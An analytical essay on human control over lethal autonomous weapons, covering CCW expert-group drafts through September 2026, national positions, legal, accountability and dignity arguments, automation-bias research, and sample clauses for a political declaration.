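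A system that cannot attack without the analyst's approval probably falls outside the GGE's characterisation of LAWS, because a human intervenes before the weapon engages. A declaration limited to LAWS would therefore probably not cover it. A declaration on all uses of lethal force would, but it would change nothing for the people on the list unless it required the analyst to exercise real judgement.

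### An invented example with twelve munitions

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area, looks for a target and dives on it. In an invented example, a commander releases 12 of them against tracked rocket launchers in a valley two kilometres long and two wide. Reconnaissance has just found several launchers there and no civilians. The munitions can stay in the air for 15 minutes, and they send pictures to an operator who must approve each dive. Under these conditions, humans make the "ultimate decision" on every reading of the phrase.

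If approval is no longer required and a munition dives unless the operator cancels within 20 seconds, the operator can still decide on each strike but doesn't have to. Being able to decide depends on the munitions attacking one at a time, because if all 12 choose targets at once, the operator has less than two seconds for each. As Human Rights Watch (2025) told the GGE, the control that a kill switch provides depends on how much time it leaves the operator.

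Suppose next that the enemy jams the radio link. No person can stop a strike, but the commander has still decided on the attack as a whole, with a good idea of what is in the valley and how long the munitions will search it. However, vehicles can enter the valley during the fifteen-minute search. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour crosses it in three minutes, and could have been ten kilometres away when the munitions took off. To make an informed decision, the commander has to know about the roads as well as the valley.

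If the munitions can search for six hours without a link, the commander is relying on a forecast. A launcher's crew may surrender in the meantime, or fleeing families may stop beside it for the night. It is doubtful that the commander has decided on those attacks in any sense that includes weighing their consequences. Reasonable people would set the limit at different points between 15 minutes and six hours, and no government has proposed a limit to the GGE that would fit every weapon.

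If the area is widened to 20 kilometres by 20, a hundred times as large and with villages in it, and the munitions can search for a day, the commander no longer knows where or when the strikes will happen, or who will be nearby. A human still has authority over the mission, having chosen the class of vehicle, the boundary, the duration and the number of munitions. If the software can add new types of vehicle to its targets, or cross the boundary when it runs out of launchers to attack, that authority is lost too. Only Deveraux's argument, that people are in control because they designed the weapon and sent it, would still apply.

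| Mission of the 12 munitions | A person approves each strike | A person can stop each strike | A person decides on the attack as a whole | A person sets the mission and its limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km², 15 minutes, approval needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 km², 15 minutes, 20 seconds to cancel | No | Yes, if the strikes come one at a time | Yes | Yes |
| 4 km², 15 minutes, no link | No | No | Yes | Yes |
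| 4 km², six hours, no link | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| 400 km², 24 hours, no link | No | No | No | Yes |
| 400 km², 24 hours, no link, software can change the limits | No | No | No | No |

Restoring the link can make up for some of the lost knowledge. With pictures and 20 seconds to cancel, the operator can again stop individual strikes anywhere in the 400 square kilometres. But the operator will see the launcher and may miss a clinic outside the camera's view, and will know much less about the surroundings than someone who had studied one valley.

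Article 36 proposed in 2017 that governments examine these conditions together when they review a weapon. Its questions concern the area, the duration, the number of times the weapon may apply force, the ability to deactivate it and the "target profile". The profile is the sensor data that the weapon uses to identify a target. A broad profile may call for a smaller area and a shorter time. If the commander had chosen lorries instead of tracked rocket launchers, even the 15-minute mission would be hard to defend, because farmers also drive lorries. The GGE's draft of December 2025 listed limits on the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements, but gave no figures.

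Article 36 admitted that its questions do not clearly separate sufficient from insufficient control. That flexibility suits a commander at sea, who may have no civilians within 50 kilometres. But it also allows two governments to ask the same questions about the same 12 munitions, reach opposite answers, and each claim that a human made the ultimate decision.

### France's mission framework and control over each attack

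France's *Possible consensus recommendations*, a 2021 contribution to the GGE, divided LAWS into two groups. "Fully" autonomous weapons can act without any human supervision or dependence on a chain of command, by setting their own objectives or by changing their programme or mission framework without human validation. France wanted states to promise not to develop, acquire or use them. "Partially" autonomous weapons can identify, classify and engage targets, but only within a framework that military commanders have set after assessing the situation. France considered these useful and wanted states to regulate them nationally.

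For partially autonomous weapons, humans would define and validate the rules of use, the rules of engagement and a precise framework for the mission, and would "make critical decisions over the use of force". Under the September 2021 joint outline with Germany, the framework covers the objective, the types of targets and the restrictions in time and space, and a human must approve any substantial change to it. Commanders keep communication links and can deactivate the weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible".

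It is not obvious which decisions are critical. In the joint outline, humans judge whether a particular attack would respect IHL and "thus take critical decisions". The word "thus" suggests that judging the attack is the critical decision, and that nobody has to approve each strike within it. France's 2025 position, as Varella reports it, also suggests this reading. France told the consultation that humans should exercise control and judgement when they develop and program a system and when they define its operational framework. The weapon's compliance with IHL would then depend on the quality of that framework. Some situations would need more direct control during use, such as deactivating the system where feasible.

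France treats the ultimate decision as a matter of authority, but it attaches useful conditions. It would rule out munitions that add new targets by themselves, and its requirement of a precise framework counts against sending munitions over 400 square kilometres for a day. The six-hour mission in the valley could be acceptable if commanders set its limits carefully enough. The exception for cases where deactivation is not technically feasible weakens the position, because it could cover a munition built without a receiver as well as one whose radio is jammed.

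The French position is also clearer than the Franco-German proposal of 2017. Article 36 complained at the time that the proposal reserved the term LAWS for fully autonomous weapons and then suggested that these could remain under "sufficient" human control. France's later division removed that confusion but somewhat weakened the ban. Few commanders would want a weapon that sets its own objectives and ignores the chain of command, so a promise not to build one restricts militaries very little.

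In an April 2018 statement on the Human Rights Watch website, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called on states to require meaningful human control over the selection and engagement of targets, "and for each individual attack". It wanted a ban on weapons that operate without such control. This was a stricter demand than France's, which starts from the mission. Under the campaign's standard, even a well-drawn mission framework would not be enough if a weapon could start several attacks within it.

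This does not necessarily mean that a person must press a button before every strike. Article 36, a founding member of the campaign, accepts that control is never absolute, and Human Rights Watch said the same in 2025. Much depends on whether the 12 munitions are carrying out one attack or 12. One informed decision might count as control over an individual attack if the launchers stand close together and the munitions strike within minutes, but it could not if the munitions strike at different hours in different villages. The campaign's more recent wording, in Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), is meaningful human control "in the use of force". This does not specify whether control must apply to each individual attack, but it is accompanied by a rejection of the automation of killing.

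Timing is the firmer point of disagreement. Human Rights Watch argued in 2025 that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because proportionality requires the user to determine whether the civilian harm of a specific attack would be excessive while circumstances are changing quickly. *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) instead proposes that commanders deliberate before deployment and record the result in an "advance control directive", which would give them the time that the analyst with ten seconds lacks. The chapter compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients settle their medical treatment before they become too ill to choose. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because patients consent to their own treatment while civilians near a target have not consented to the attack. Still, early deliberation can improve a decision, and Human Rights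 Watch's objection is strongest where that deliberation replaces a later look at the target.

Most governments that spoke at the 2025 consultation were closer to France on this question. Australia, Brazil and Germany agreed that direct control is not always necessary, and Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before a weapon selects its target. Russia also accepted indirect control but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of control. Austria insisted on control in both development and engagement. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September 2026 that the requirement for human judgement and control in the set of elements should not mean constant direct control at every phase.

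A practical argument supports the majority view. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that it is paradoxical to deploy an autonomous system and then restrict its abilities to meet a requirement for human control, and proposes speaking of "command" instead. A military that buys 12 munitions so that one operator can manage them all will not want to hire 12 operators. But this shows only that human control is inconvenient, and governments already accept inconvenience when they forbid other ways of fighting.

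France and Brazil want the degree of human control to depend on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, so a remote area might justify less control. Human Rights Watch objects, citing the history of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Their supporters used to argue that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but once states had the weapons, they repeatedly fired them into cities and towns. Human Rights Watch therefore wants the available level of human judgement and control to determine where a weapon may operate. Armed forces would first have to establish whether anyone can assess the surroundings and stop a strike, and then choose where to use the weapon.

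## Why the decision should stay with humans, and the objections

Governments and campaigners give three main reasons why humans should make the final decisions on lethal force: international humanitarian law (IHL) requires it, somebody must answer for every killing, and a machine cannot grasp the value of a life. These reasons support different commitments. Someone who cares only about IHL could accept a weapon that uses a sensor to select which tank to destroy. The third reason, which concerns human dignity, may lead someone to object to the same weapon even if it never makes a mistake.

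### The legal argument

The IHL rules on attacks require people to judge particular circumstances, such as whether a borrowed bus is still carrying troops. The GGE on LAWS stated in its December 2025 draft that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) makes the same point. Supporters of human control conclude that people must keep the decision, because an officer who leaves it to a machine is delegating a legal duty to something that cannot hold one.

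Opponents reply that IHL never mentions human control and regulates the attack, not the process behind it. The United States reads the rules as governing "attacks" rather than the firing or activation of a weapon. One shot may be only part of an attack, and switching a weapon on may not be an attack at all. Every soldier also does not have to carry out every duty, since a commander may decide which precautions are feasible and leave another unit to warn the civilians. Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) goes further and treats "meaningful human control" as a concept with no general relevance to the law.

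The objection is right that the argument is missing a step. A ship's captain has a duty to avoid collisions but may use an autopilot. An officer could likewise meet the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians by using a weapon that reliably tells them apart. If the duty falls on people, it follows only that a person must be able to make sure the attack complies.

That requirement is still demanding, and the American paper accepts more of it than the objection suggests. Before activating a system that shoots down rockets, a commander has to judge that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive. The commander might base this on evidence that the system reliably fires only at projectiles and that its shells destroy themselves in the air if they miss. A commander can make that judgement for one base under fire, but hardly for 400 square kilometres of villages over a whole day. The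 legal argument therefore does set a limit, because someone must know enough about the weapon and the place to judge the whole attack, and that judgement must hold until the attack ends.

The GGE's draft took roughly this approach. It called for human judgement and control to ensure that LAWS comply with the law. One of its measures was to have a human assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of letting a system identify, select and engage targets. A later draft also required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) considers these requirements part of putting the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, Turkey insisted that the references to human judgement and control set no standard beyond existing IHL.

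The duty to take precautions may even favour autonomous weapons. The American paper describes a hypothetical autonomous system that attacks enemy forces as they enter an area. If it distinguished military targets from civilians better than a minefield or artillery fire, a commander might have to use it as an extra precaution. This is a good argument against mines and barrages, but the paper does not compare the system with a version in which a person approves each strike, which the commander may also have available.

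Austria answered differently at the 2025 consultation. According to Varella, it said that nothing prohibits states from developing IHL further and that doing so is their job. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, added that the drafters of the CCW had not imagined weapons with so much autonomy. Austria's argument avoids the dispute over what IHL already requires, but Austria then needs another reason for wanting the new rule.

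### The accountability argument

When an attack kills someone unlawfully, somebody must answer for it by explaining what happened, accepting punishment or compensating the family. A machine cannot meaningfully do any of these, and the GGE agreed in 2018 that accountability cannot pass to machines. The argument is that if a machine made the decision, nobody would be left to answer for it, so a person must decide.

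The usual objection is that the commander who deploys the weapon is already accountable for its use. In its 2021 paper, Russia places responsibility for the use of LAWS on the official who gives the weapon its task and orders its use, and expects that official to have adequate knowledge and skills. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*, an expert who addressed the GGE in 2017 argued that there was no accountability gap and that only a change in the law could create one, because the law already holds people accountable when they misuse equipment or make bad choices.

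Holding the commander responsible works well when he has been careless. An officer who sends munitions into a valley full of refugees is to blame whatever the software does. But an officer might study the valley, choose a weapon that has passed every test and set sensible limits, and the software might still mistake a bus for a rocket launcher. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Legal Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* points to obstacles in holding operators criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand, and to legal difficulties in finding programmers and developers responsible under civil law. The officer may be formally responsible, but a court that asks whether he intended or foresaw the passengers' deaths will probably acquit him.

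Ordinary weapons leave the same gap in responsibility, as when a missile malfunctions and hits a farmhouse, and few people conclude that armies should give up missiles. Autonomy could widen the gap, though, because mistakes a gunner used to make would instead be made by software that many people built and nobody fully understands.

Investigators can also ask a gunner why he fired. David Shim, a South Korean robotics researcher, told the GGE that this was the key benefit of a human operator, and suggested programming a similar process into LAWS. The United States proposed automatic logs of a weapon's operation, and software that flags unusual uses for review. Logs may well be more reliable than a frightened soldier's memory. Logs can show what the weapon detected and when it fired, but somebody still has to decide whether anyone was at fault.

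A state can compensate families even if no individual is guilty, so compensation does not require a human to have chosen the target. Punishment requires a person to be at fault, so the accountability argument supports a rule that an identifiable person must understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it is likely to do, but it does not show that this person must approve each strike.

The GGE's December draft contained practical measures such as understandable interfaces, clear instructions and training. Stop Killer Robots welcomed them in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) because users need a working understanding of a system to control it. The draft would also require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may violate IHL, which leaves the investigation to the state whose forces carried out the attack. Russia would leave even more to that state.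 *No New Rules Needed*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, describes Russia's position as accepting human accountability while letting each government decide how to exercise it. Victims in another country would then depend largely on the goodwill of the government that attacked them.

### The dignity argument

Every person has inherent worth, and respecting that worth when deciding whether to kill someone requires some understanding of what the person would lose. A machine has no such understanding. So a machine that selects a person to kill violates that person's dignity, even if the person is a lawful target and the shot is accurate.

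Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes this argument and adds that algorithms dehumanise people by reducing them to data points. The organisation's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* also connects dignity with restraint, arguing that compassion moves people to treat one another humanely and that machines cannot feel compassion.

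The obvious objection is that an artillery shell cannot grasp the value of a life either. Supporters can answer that the shell does not select anyone. A gunner or commander chose where it would land and could have thought about the people there. This answer is convincing for a shell aimed at a bunker, but less so for a barrage fired at a map square.

Mines are a harder case for the dignity argument. A mine kills whoever sets it off, and the soldier who laid it may have been gone for months. The United States points out that armies can lawfully lay anti-tank mines without intending to hit any specific tank. Although this point is about law rather than dignity, it shows that armies have long accepted killing people whom nobody selected. Supporters of the argument cannot easily reply that a mine is different because it uses no data about its victim. Weight sets off many mines, and Human Rights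 Watch lists weight, along with heat and sound, among the characteristics by which an autonomous weapon might identify a person.

The most consistent reply is to condemn such mines too. Most states have joined a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, although the main reason for the ban was the harm to civilians long after wars had ended. Anyone who gives this reply must also address anti-tank mines, which kill the crew.

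Another objection is that a human decision may confer little dignity. A tired gunner who fires without thinking can understand the value of a life but doesn't use that ability. Human Rights Watch concedes that people violate rights, sometimes egregiously, but replies that they also respect others' rights every day. So the gunner's victim at least had a chance of mercy, which a machine could not offer. Reasonable people disagree about whether that chance matters to someone who dies either way, and testing a weapon cannot settle this moral question.

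If the argument is sound, it applies most clearly to weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on autonomous weapons of this kind in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends prohibiting systems designed or used to target humans directly.

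This limit is practical but not entirely principled, because a tank usually has people inside. In 2018 the ICRC said that ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel systems and even restrict weapons against objects, depending on the risk to human life (in an extract published by the Arms Control Association).

Russia argued in a 2021 paper that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience cannot by themselves justify prohibiting a type of weapon. These ethical standards come from the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects civilians and combatants where no specific treaty rule applies. The GGE's draft repeated the clause. Human Rights Watch thinks it obliges states to take ethical concerns into account, a weaker claim than the one Russia rejects.

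### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

All three arguments face the objection that machines may kill fewer civilians by mistake than humans do. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) lists ways autonomy could protect civilians, such as munitions that disarm themselves and software that searches drone video for people near a target. One historical example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

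The example shows the value of precision, but people had chosen the bridge. In much of the paper's other evidence, such as a missile that can deliver a small warhead within a metre of its intended target, a machine also carries out a human decision more accurately or gives a person better information. These cases provide little evidence about what happens when the machine selects the target.

Two of the examples are closer to the question. The CBU-105, an air-dropped bomb, releases submunitions that use sensors to find tanks and armoured vehicles, which should cause less harm than scattering unguided bomblets over the same ground. Automatic defences against rockets and mortars improve the human decision that follows by giving troops more time, so that they need not fire back at once into a place where civilians may be sheltering. But the paper never compares how often machines and people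 attack the wrong target.

Russia makes a broader claim with less evidence. Its 2021 paper said that LAWS could reduce harm caused by operators' errors, their mental or physical state, and their "ethical, religious or moral values". Russia (2024) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that such weapons could be much more effective than human operators and make errors less likely, but it gave no figures. Human Rights Watch counts on some of the values listed in the 2021 paper to restrain soldiers. A soldier's values can presumably cause harm or prevent it, since religious hatred may lead one soldier to shoot a prisoner and pity may lead another to refuse.

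Accidents also provide evidence on both sides. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The operators usually relied on the automatic settings.

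A human decision may not be the safer one. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, recommended that CCW discussions focus on preventing mistaken attacks instead of on processes such as human control. This is sensible where reliable evidence exists, but a weapon that makes few errors in tests may make more once an enemy disguises its vehicles. Every munition with the same software may also make the same mistake, whereas a hundred gunners are unlikely to all misidentify a bus in the same way.

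If a machine proved more accurate under realistic conditions than a person using the same sensors, the legal argument for human approval would be much weaker, though someone would still have to be responsible for the remaining errors. Supporters of the dignity argument would have to accept some additional civilian deaths to keep machines from choosing whom to kill. They could reduce the number of deaths by applying their rule only to weapons that target people and allowing automatic defences against rockets.

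### Human approval in name only

Another objection is that a promise of human approval may achieve very little, because people can defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Horowitz and Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

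Participants had to identify aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

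Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background seems to make people more willing to follow a machine. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. These figures measure willingness to follow advice, and some of the people who switched were correcting a mistake.

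Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, practice scores and trust in AI.

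The cadets also took reliability into account. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably includes many trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

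The result is encouraging for military training, though it does not prove that training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and the public had answered three years earlier, when AI tools were less familiar. No lives depended on the answers, and the experiment could not test whether people overlook a danger when the system raises no alarm.

Research outside the military suggests something similar. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts worked on realistic tasks from their own field. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check the advice.

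A military operator has a much better reason to check, but may have less opportunity. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps with 20 people used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If the number of targets stays the same, each person has far more of them to judge.

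More accurate machines may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations will probably check the next one less carefully. The machine's accuracy, which is the main argument for using it, therefore also weakens the human check on its remaining mistakes.

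Operators who defer to a system are not always at fault, because a military may have procedures that call for more trust in the system than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generates potential targets, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. They say its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the important human decision before any operator saw a name, and giving operators more time would not have changed it.

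### What a declaration would have to say

These findings imply that a declaration should not treat a person's approval as proof of judgement. Even an imperfect check can catch some errors, however, so the findings do not mean that machines should decide alone. The arguments for human control and the objections to it would require different commitments.

| Reason or objection | What a declaration would have to say | Must a person approve each strike? |
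|---|---|---|
| IHL requires human judgement | A person assesses the circumstances of the attack and limits the weapon so that the assessment remains valid | Only if no earlier assessment can cover the whole attack |
| Someone must answer for a killing | An identifiable person understands the weapon and answers for its use; states keep records and investigate | No |
| Machines cannot grasp the value of a life | Machines do not select people as targets | Yes, if the strike targets people; on a wider view, whenever it may kill them |
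| Machines may make fewer mistakes | States use the degree of human involvement that best protects civilians in realistic tests | Only where approval reduces mistakes |
| Approval can be nominal | Anyone who approves a strike has the time, information, training and authority to refuse | No, but approval counts only under these conditions |

A government could accept the commitments on both law and accountability and still use anti-tank munitions that find their own targets. But the dignity commitment conflicts with a general rule that the most accurate system should decide, because that rule would allow a sufficiently accurate machine to select people as targets. The 2017 promise that humans make the ultimate decisions does not resolve this conflict.

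## Drafting the text

A drafter starting from the 2017 promise has to decide, clause by clause, what endorsing governments would do differently. Political declarations on weapons usually have a preamble, a statement of scope, a central principle, practical commitments and some arrangement for follow-up. The sample clauses under the headings below are invented, and no government has proposed them. Each has a strong and a weak version, because one verb or adjective can determine whether a government has to change anything.

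The choice of verb matters even in a text that is not legally binding. In its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS wrote that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but used the softer "should ensure" for human judgement and control. A declaration can partly avoid this problem by using "we will" for new political promises and "existing law requires" for duties that states already have.

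### The declarations of 2023 and 2025

Governments already have two models from outside the CCW. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version in November. The declaration covers every military use of AI, including software unconnected to weapons. Endorsing states accept that these uses must comply with international law and should take place within "a responsible human chain of command and control". It then lists measures that states "should" take, including legal reviews, training, rigorous testing, senior officials' oversight of the most consequential systems, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

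None of this commits a state to having a human decide on an attack. Under the February version, personnel were to exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", but the revised version kept only the reference to appropriate care. A state could endorse the revised version and still send the 12 loitering munitions from the earlier example over 400 square kilometres for a day, as long as it had reviewed and tested them and trained the people who launched them.

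The February version also said that states should "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. The November version omits this sentence without explanation. The most likely reason is that most of the governments whose support the United States wanted have no nuclear weapons, so the sentence had little to do with them. The United States, France and the United Kingdom had also made the same promise in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, the version that attracted wide support lacked the declaration's most specific sentence about human control.

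By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom but not Russia or China. It has no expiry date and no procedure for withdrawal, so governments that no longer follow it may still be listed as endorsers. American policy has been changing since. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, written by a member of the US delegation to the GGE from 2022 to 2025, notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

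The second model, a declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems that France led at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, is closer to the Franco-German idea. About two dozen states endorsed it, most of them European. They pledged not to authorise life-and-death decisions by an autonomous weapon that operates "completely outside human control" and a responsible chain of command. The declaration is a political commitment by those states, and the CCW has not adopted it.

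Unlike the American text, the Paris wording addresses decisions to kill. But the word "completely" still permits many weapons. A munition that a commander launches with a target list and a boundary is not completely outside human control, even if nobody can contact it for six hours. The promise excludes much the same weapons as France's narrow ban on "fully" autonomous systems.

The two texts suggest a trade-off between the number of endorsers and the strength of their commitments. The American declaration has a wide scope and many endorsers, but commits them to little on human decisions. The Paris declaration commits its endorsers to somewhat more, but far fewer governments have endorsed it.

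### Preamble

A preamble contains no commitments, but it tells readers what the commitments are for. Governments later use it to argue about doubtful cases.

- Strong: "Convinced that people must judge the lawfulness of every attack, and that allowing machines to select people as targets raises ethical concerns even where an attack is lawful,"
- Weak: "Recognising the importance of international humanitarian law and the potential benefits of emerging technologies,"

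A government might field a sentry gun that recognises human bodies and fires at them, and that makes few errors in tests. Under the weak preamble, the government could defend the gun on accuracy alone. Under the strong preamble, it would also have to answer the ethical objection, because it had endorsed a text that recognises that objection, though the preamble would not forbid the gun.

Governments argue even over sentences that seem to require nothing. The December 2025 draft called for "due regard for ethical considerations" in the chain of command. Human Rights Watch notes that the final elements no longer mention ethics. A declaration by a smaller group of states could restore the reference. Drafters could also recall the 11 Guiding Principles in the preamble without renegotiating them, but this would carry over their vagueness about who decides.

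### Scope

The scope clause determines which weapons and which situations the promises cover.

- Strong: "This declaration applies to every weapon that can select and engage targets without human intervention, and to every system that proposes targets for a person to approve."
- Weak: "This declaration applies to the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems in armed conflict."

Under the weak wording, a military could keep giving its analysts ten seconds to approve each target, as in the earlier example. The strong wording covers both the analysts' systems and automatic defences against rockets and mortars, so the central clause would have to allow such defences.

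References to AI need care, because a commitment on "AI-enabled" weapons could miss an anti-tank munition whose manufacturer denies that it contains any AI. The GGE avoids disputes over what counts as AI by characterising weapons by what they can do.

During the last week of the Group of Governmental Experts' talks, delegations disagreed about whether lethal autonomous weapons systems must comply only with international humanitarian law (IHL) or with "applicable international law, in particular IHL". A United Nations transcript shows Bangladesh defending the wider phrase because human rights law, international criminal law and the rules on state responsibility may also matter. Israel feared that the wider phrase would bring in obligations from other legal regimes. The United Kingdom offered a compromise, "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which follows the Convention's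 preamble.

A declaration limited to international humanitarian law (IHL) would not cover an autonomous gun that a police force mounted on a border fence in peacetime, because IHL would not apply. The ICRC has warned that armed forces' anti-personnel systems could come to be used in law enforcement, where human rights law generally allows force only as a last resort. A declaration adopted under the CCW could hardly regulate the police, since the convention concerns armed conflict, but states could do so in a declaration issued outside the convention.

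### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

The central clause has the longest drafting history, and the same few nouns recur in a different order each time.

The American formula came first. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This requirement applies to the weapon's design, so a weapon with a screen and an abort button allows its operator to exercise judgment even if the operator is too busy to look at the screen.

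American legislators have proposed firmer wording. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June 2026. It would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate levels of judgement, so giving them a means of control that they never use would no longer be enough. The bill also refers to "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", whereas the 2017 proposal used "ultimate" to describe the decision.

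Campaigners preferred "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 had introduced by 2013. Article 36 (2016) defended "meaningful" as a way to set a minimum. It argued that existing law already calls for human judgement and control over individual attacks, but that this requirement could be diluted until it meant nothing unless states agreed that the control had to be substantial. According to Just Security, a majority of states in the GGE want this standard, while the United States and other opponents object that it means different things to different states and in different contexts. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to "appropriate".

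In October 2022, Austria delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons on behalf of 70 states from both camps in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023) calls it the first joint statement on the subject in the General Assembly and the largest group statement on it in any forum up to then. The states stressed that people need to exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" in the use of weapons.

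The statement's wording combines "control", the campaigners' term, with "judgment", the American term, and adds "involvement". Its adjective, "appropriate", comes from the American directive. The statement also acknowledged that states might understand these terms differently. The United States joined it a year after rejecting a treaty. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the statement called for "appropriate rules and measures", with principles, good practices, limitations and constraints as examples. Governments could interpret that list as including a treaty or not.

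The statement is probably the closest to a multilateral version of the 2017 proposal, since it affirmed a human role without creating law. But it did not specify who decides on an attack or when. A state could claim to satisfy it by giving one officer "involvement" in programming a weapon and another "control" over its launch.

The GGE's draft of December 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the group had provisionally agreed on the understanding that no part of the text was final until all of it was. The word "context" reassured governments that feared one rule for every weapon, while the list of limits that followed reassured the others. Varella reports that Article 36 had told the consultation in 2025 that such terms were an "overarching shorthand" for the human element. On this view, the phrase matters less than the measures attached to it. Lieber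 Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) records that, at the March 2026 session, several states pressed for binding language that would apply the phrase throughout a weapon's life.

Just Security reports that by late August the draft required "human judgment and control with regard to LAWS" and added that this "does not imply constant direct human control". The reference to context had moved from the main phrase to a list of factors for deciding how much judgement and control a situation needs.

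During the final week, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer modified "control". Israel welcomed the change. In its view, the earlier wording suggested a person supervising the weapon throughout its operation, whereas people can also exercise judgment through design, planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom agreed with the change because some of the controls that keep a weapon lawful are not human, such as a boundary written into a munition's software.

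Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old word order but could accept the new one. Greece thought the rest of the paragraph made clear that people exercise the control. Canada's support depended on keeping the second half, in which people determine how much control is necessary.

The British point about software is correct, but a boundary in the code limits a weapon only as well as the person who chose it understood the area. If "control" can be entirely technical, the human contribution is reduced to "judgement", which was already the American position.

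### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The adopted elements keep the reversed phrase. The chair told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. According to the United Nations transcript, they also specify how people exercise that control and judgement and list relevant measures. The CCW's parties have therefore agreed on language about a human role, but not on a human decision for each attack.

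Several other provisions were cut during drafting. Drafts circulated in July and on 3 September, and delegations made the last changes on the final night.

| Subject | Drafts | Elements adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law that LAWS must respect | "Applicable international law, in particular IHL" | International law applicable in armed conflict, on the chair's account; only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch |
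| Ethics | A human able to assess ethical considerations as well as legal duties | No reference |
| Technical qualities | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | No reference |
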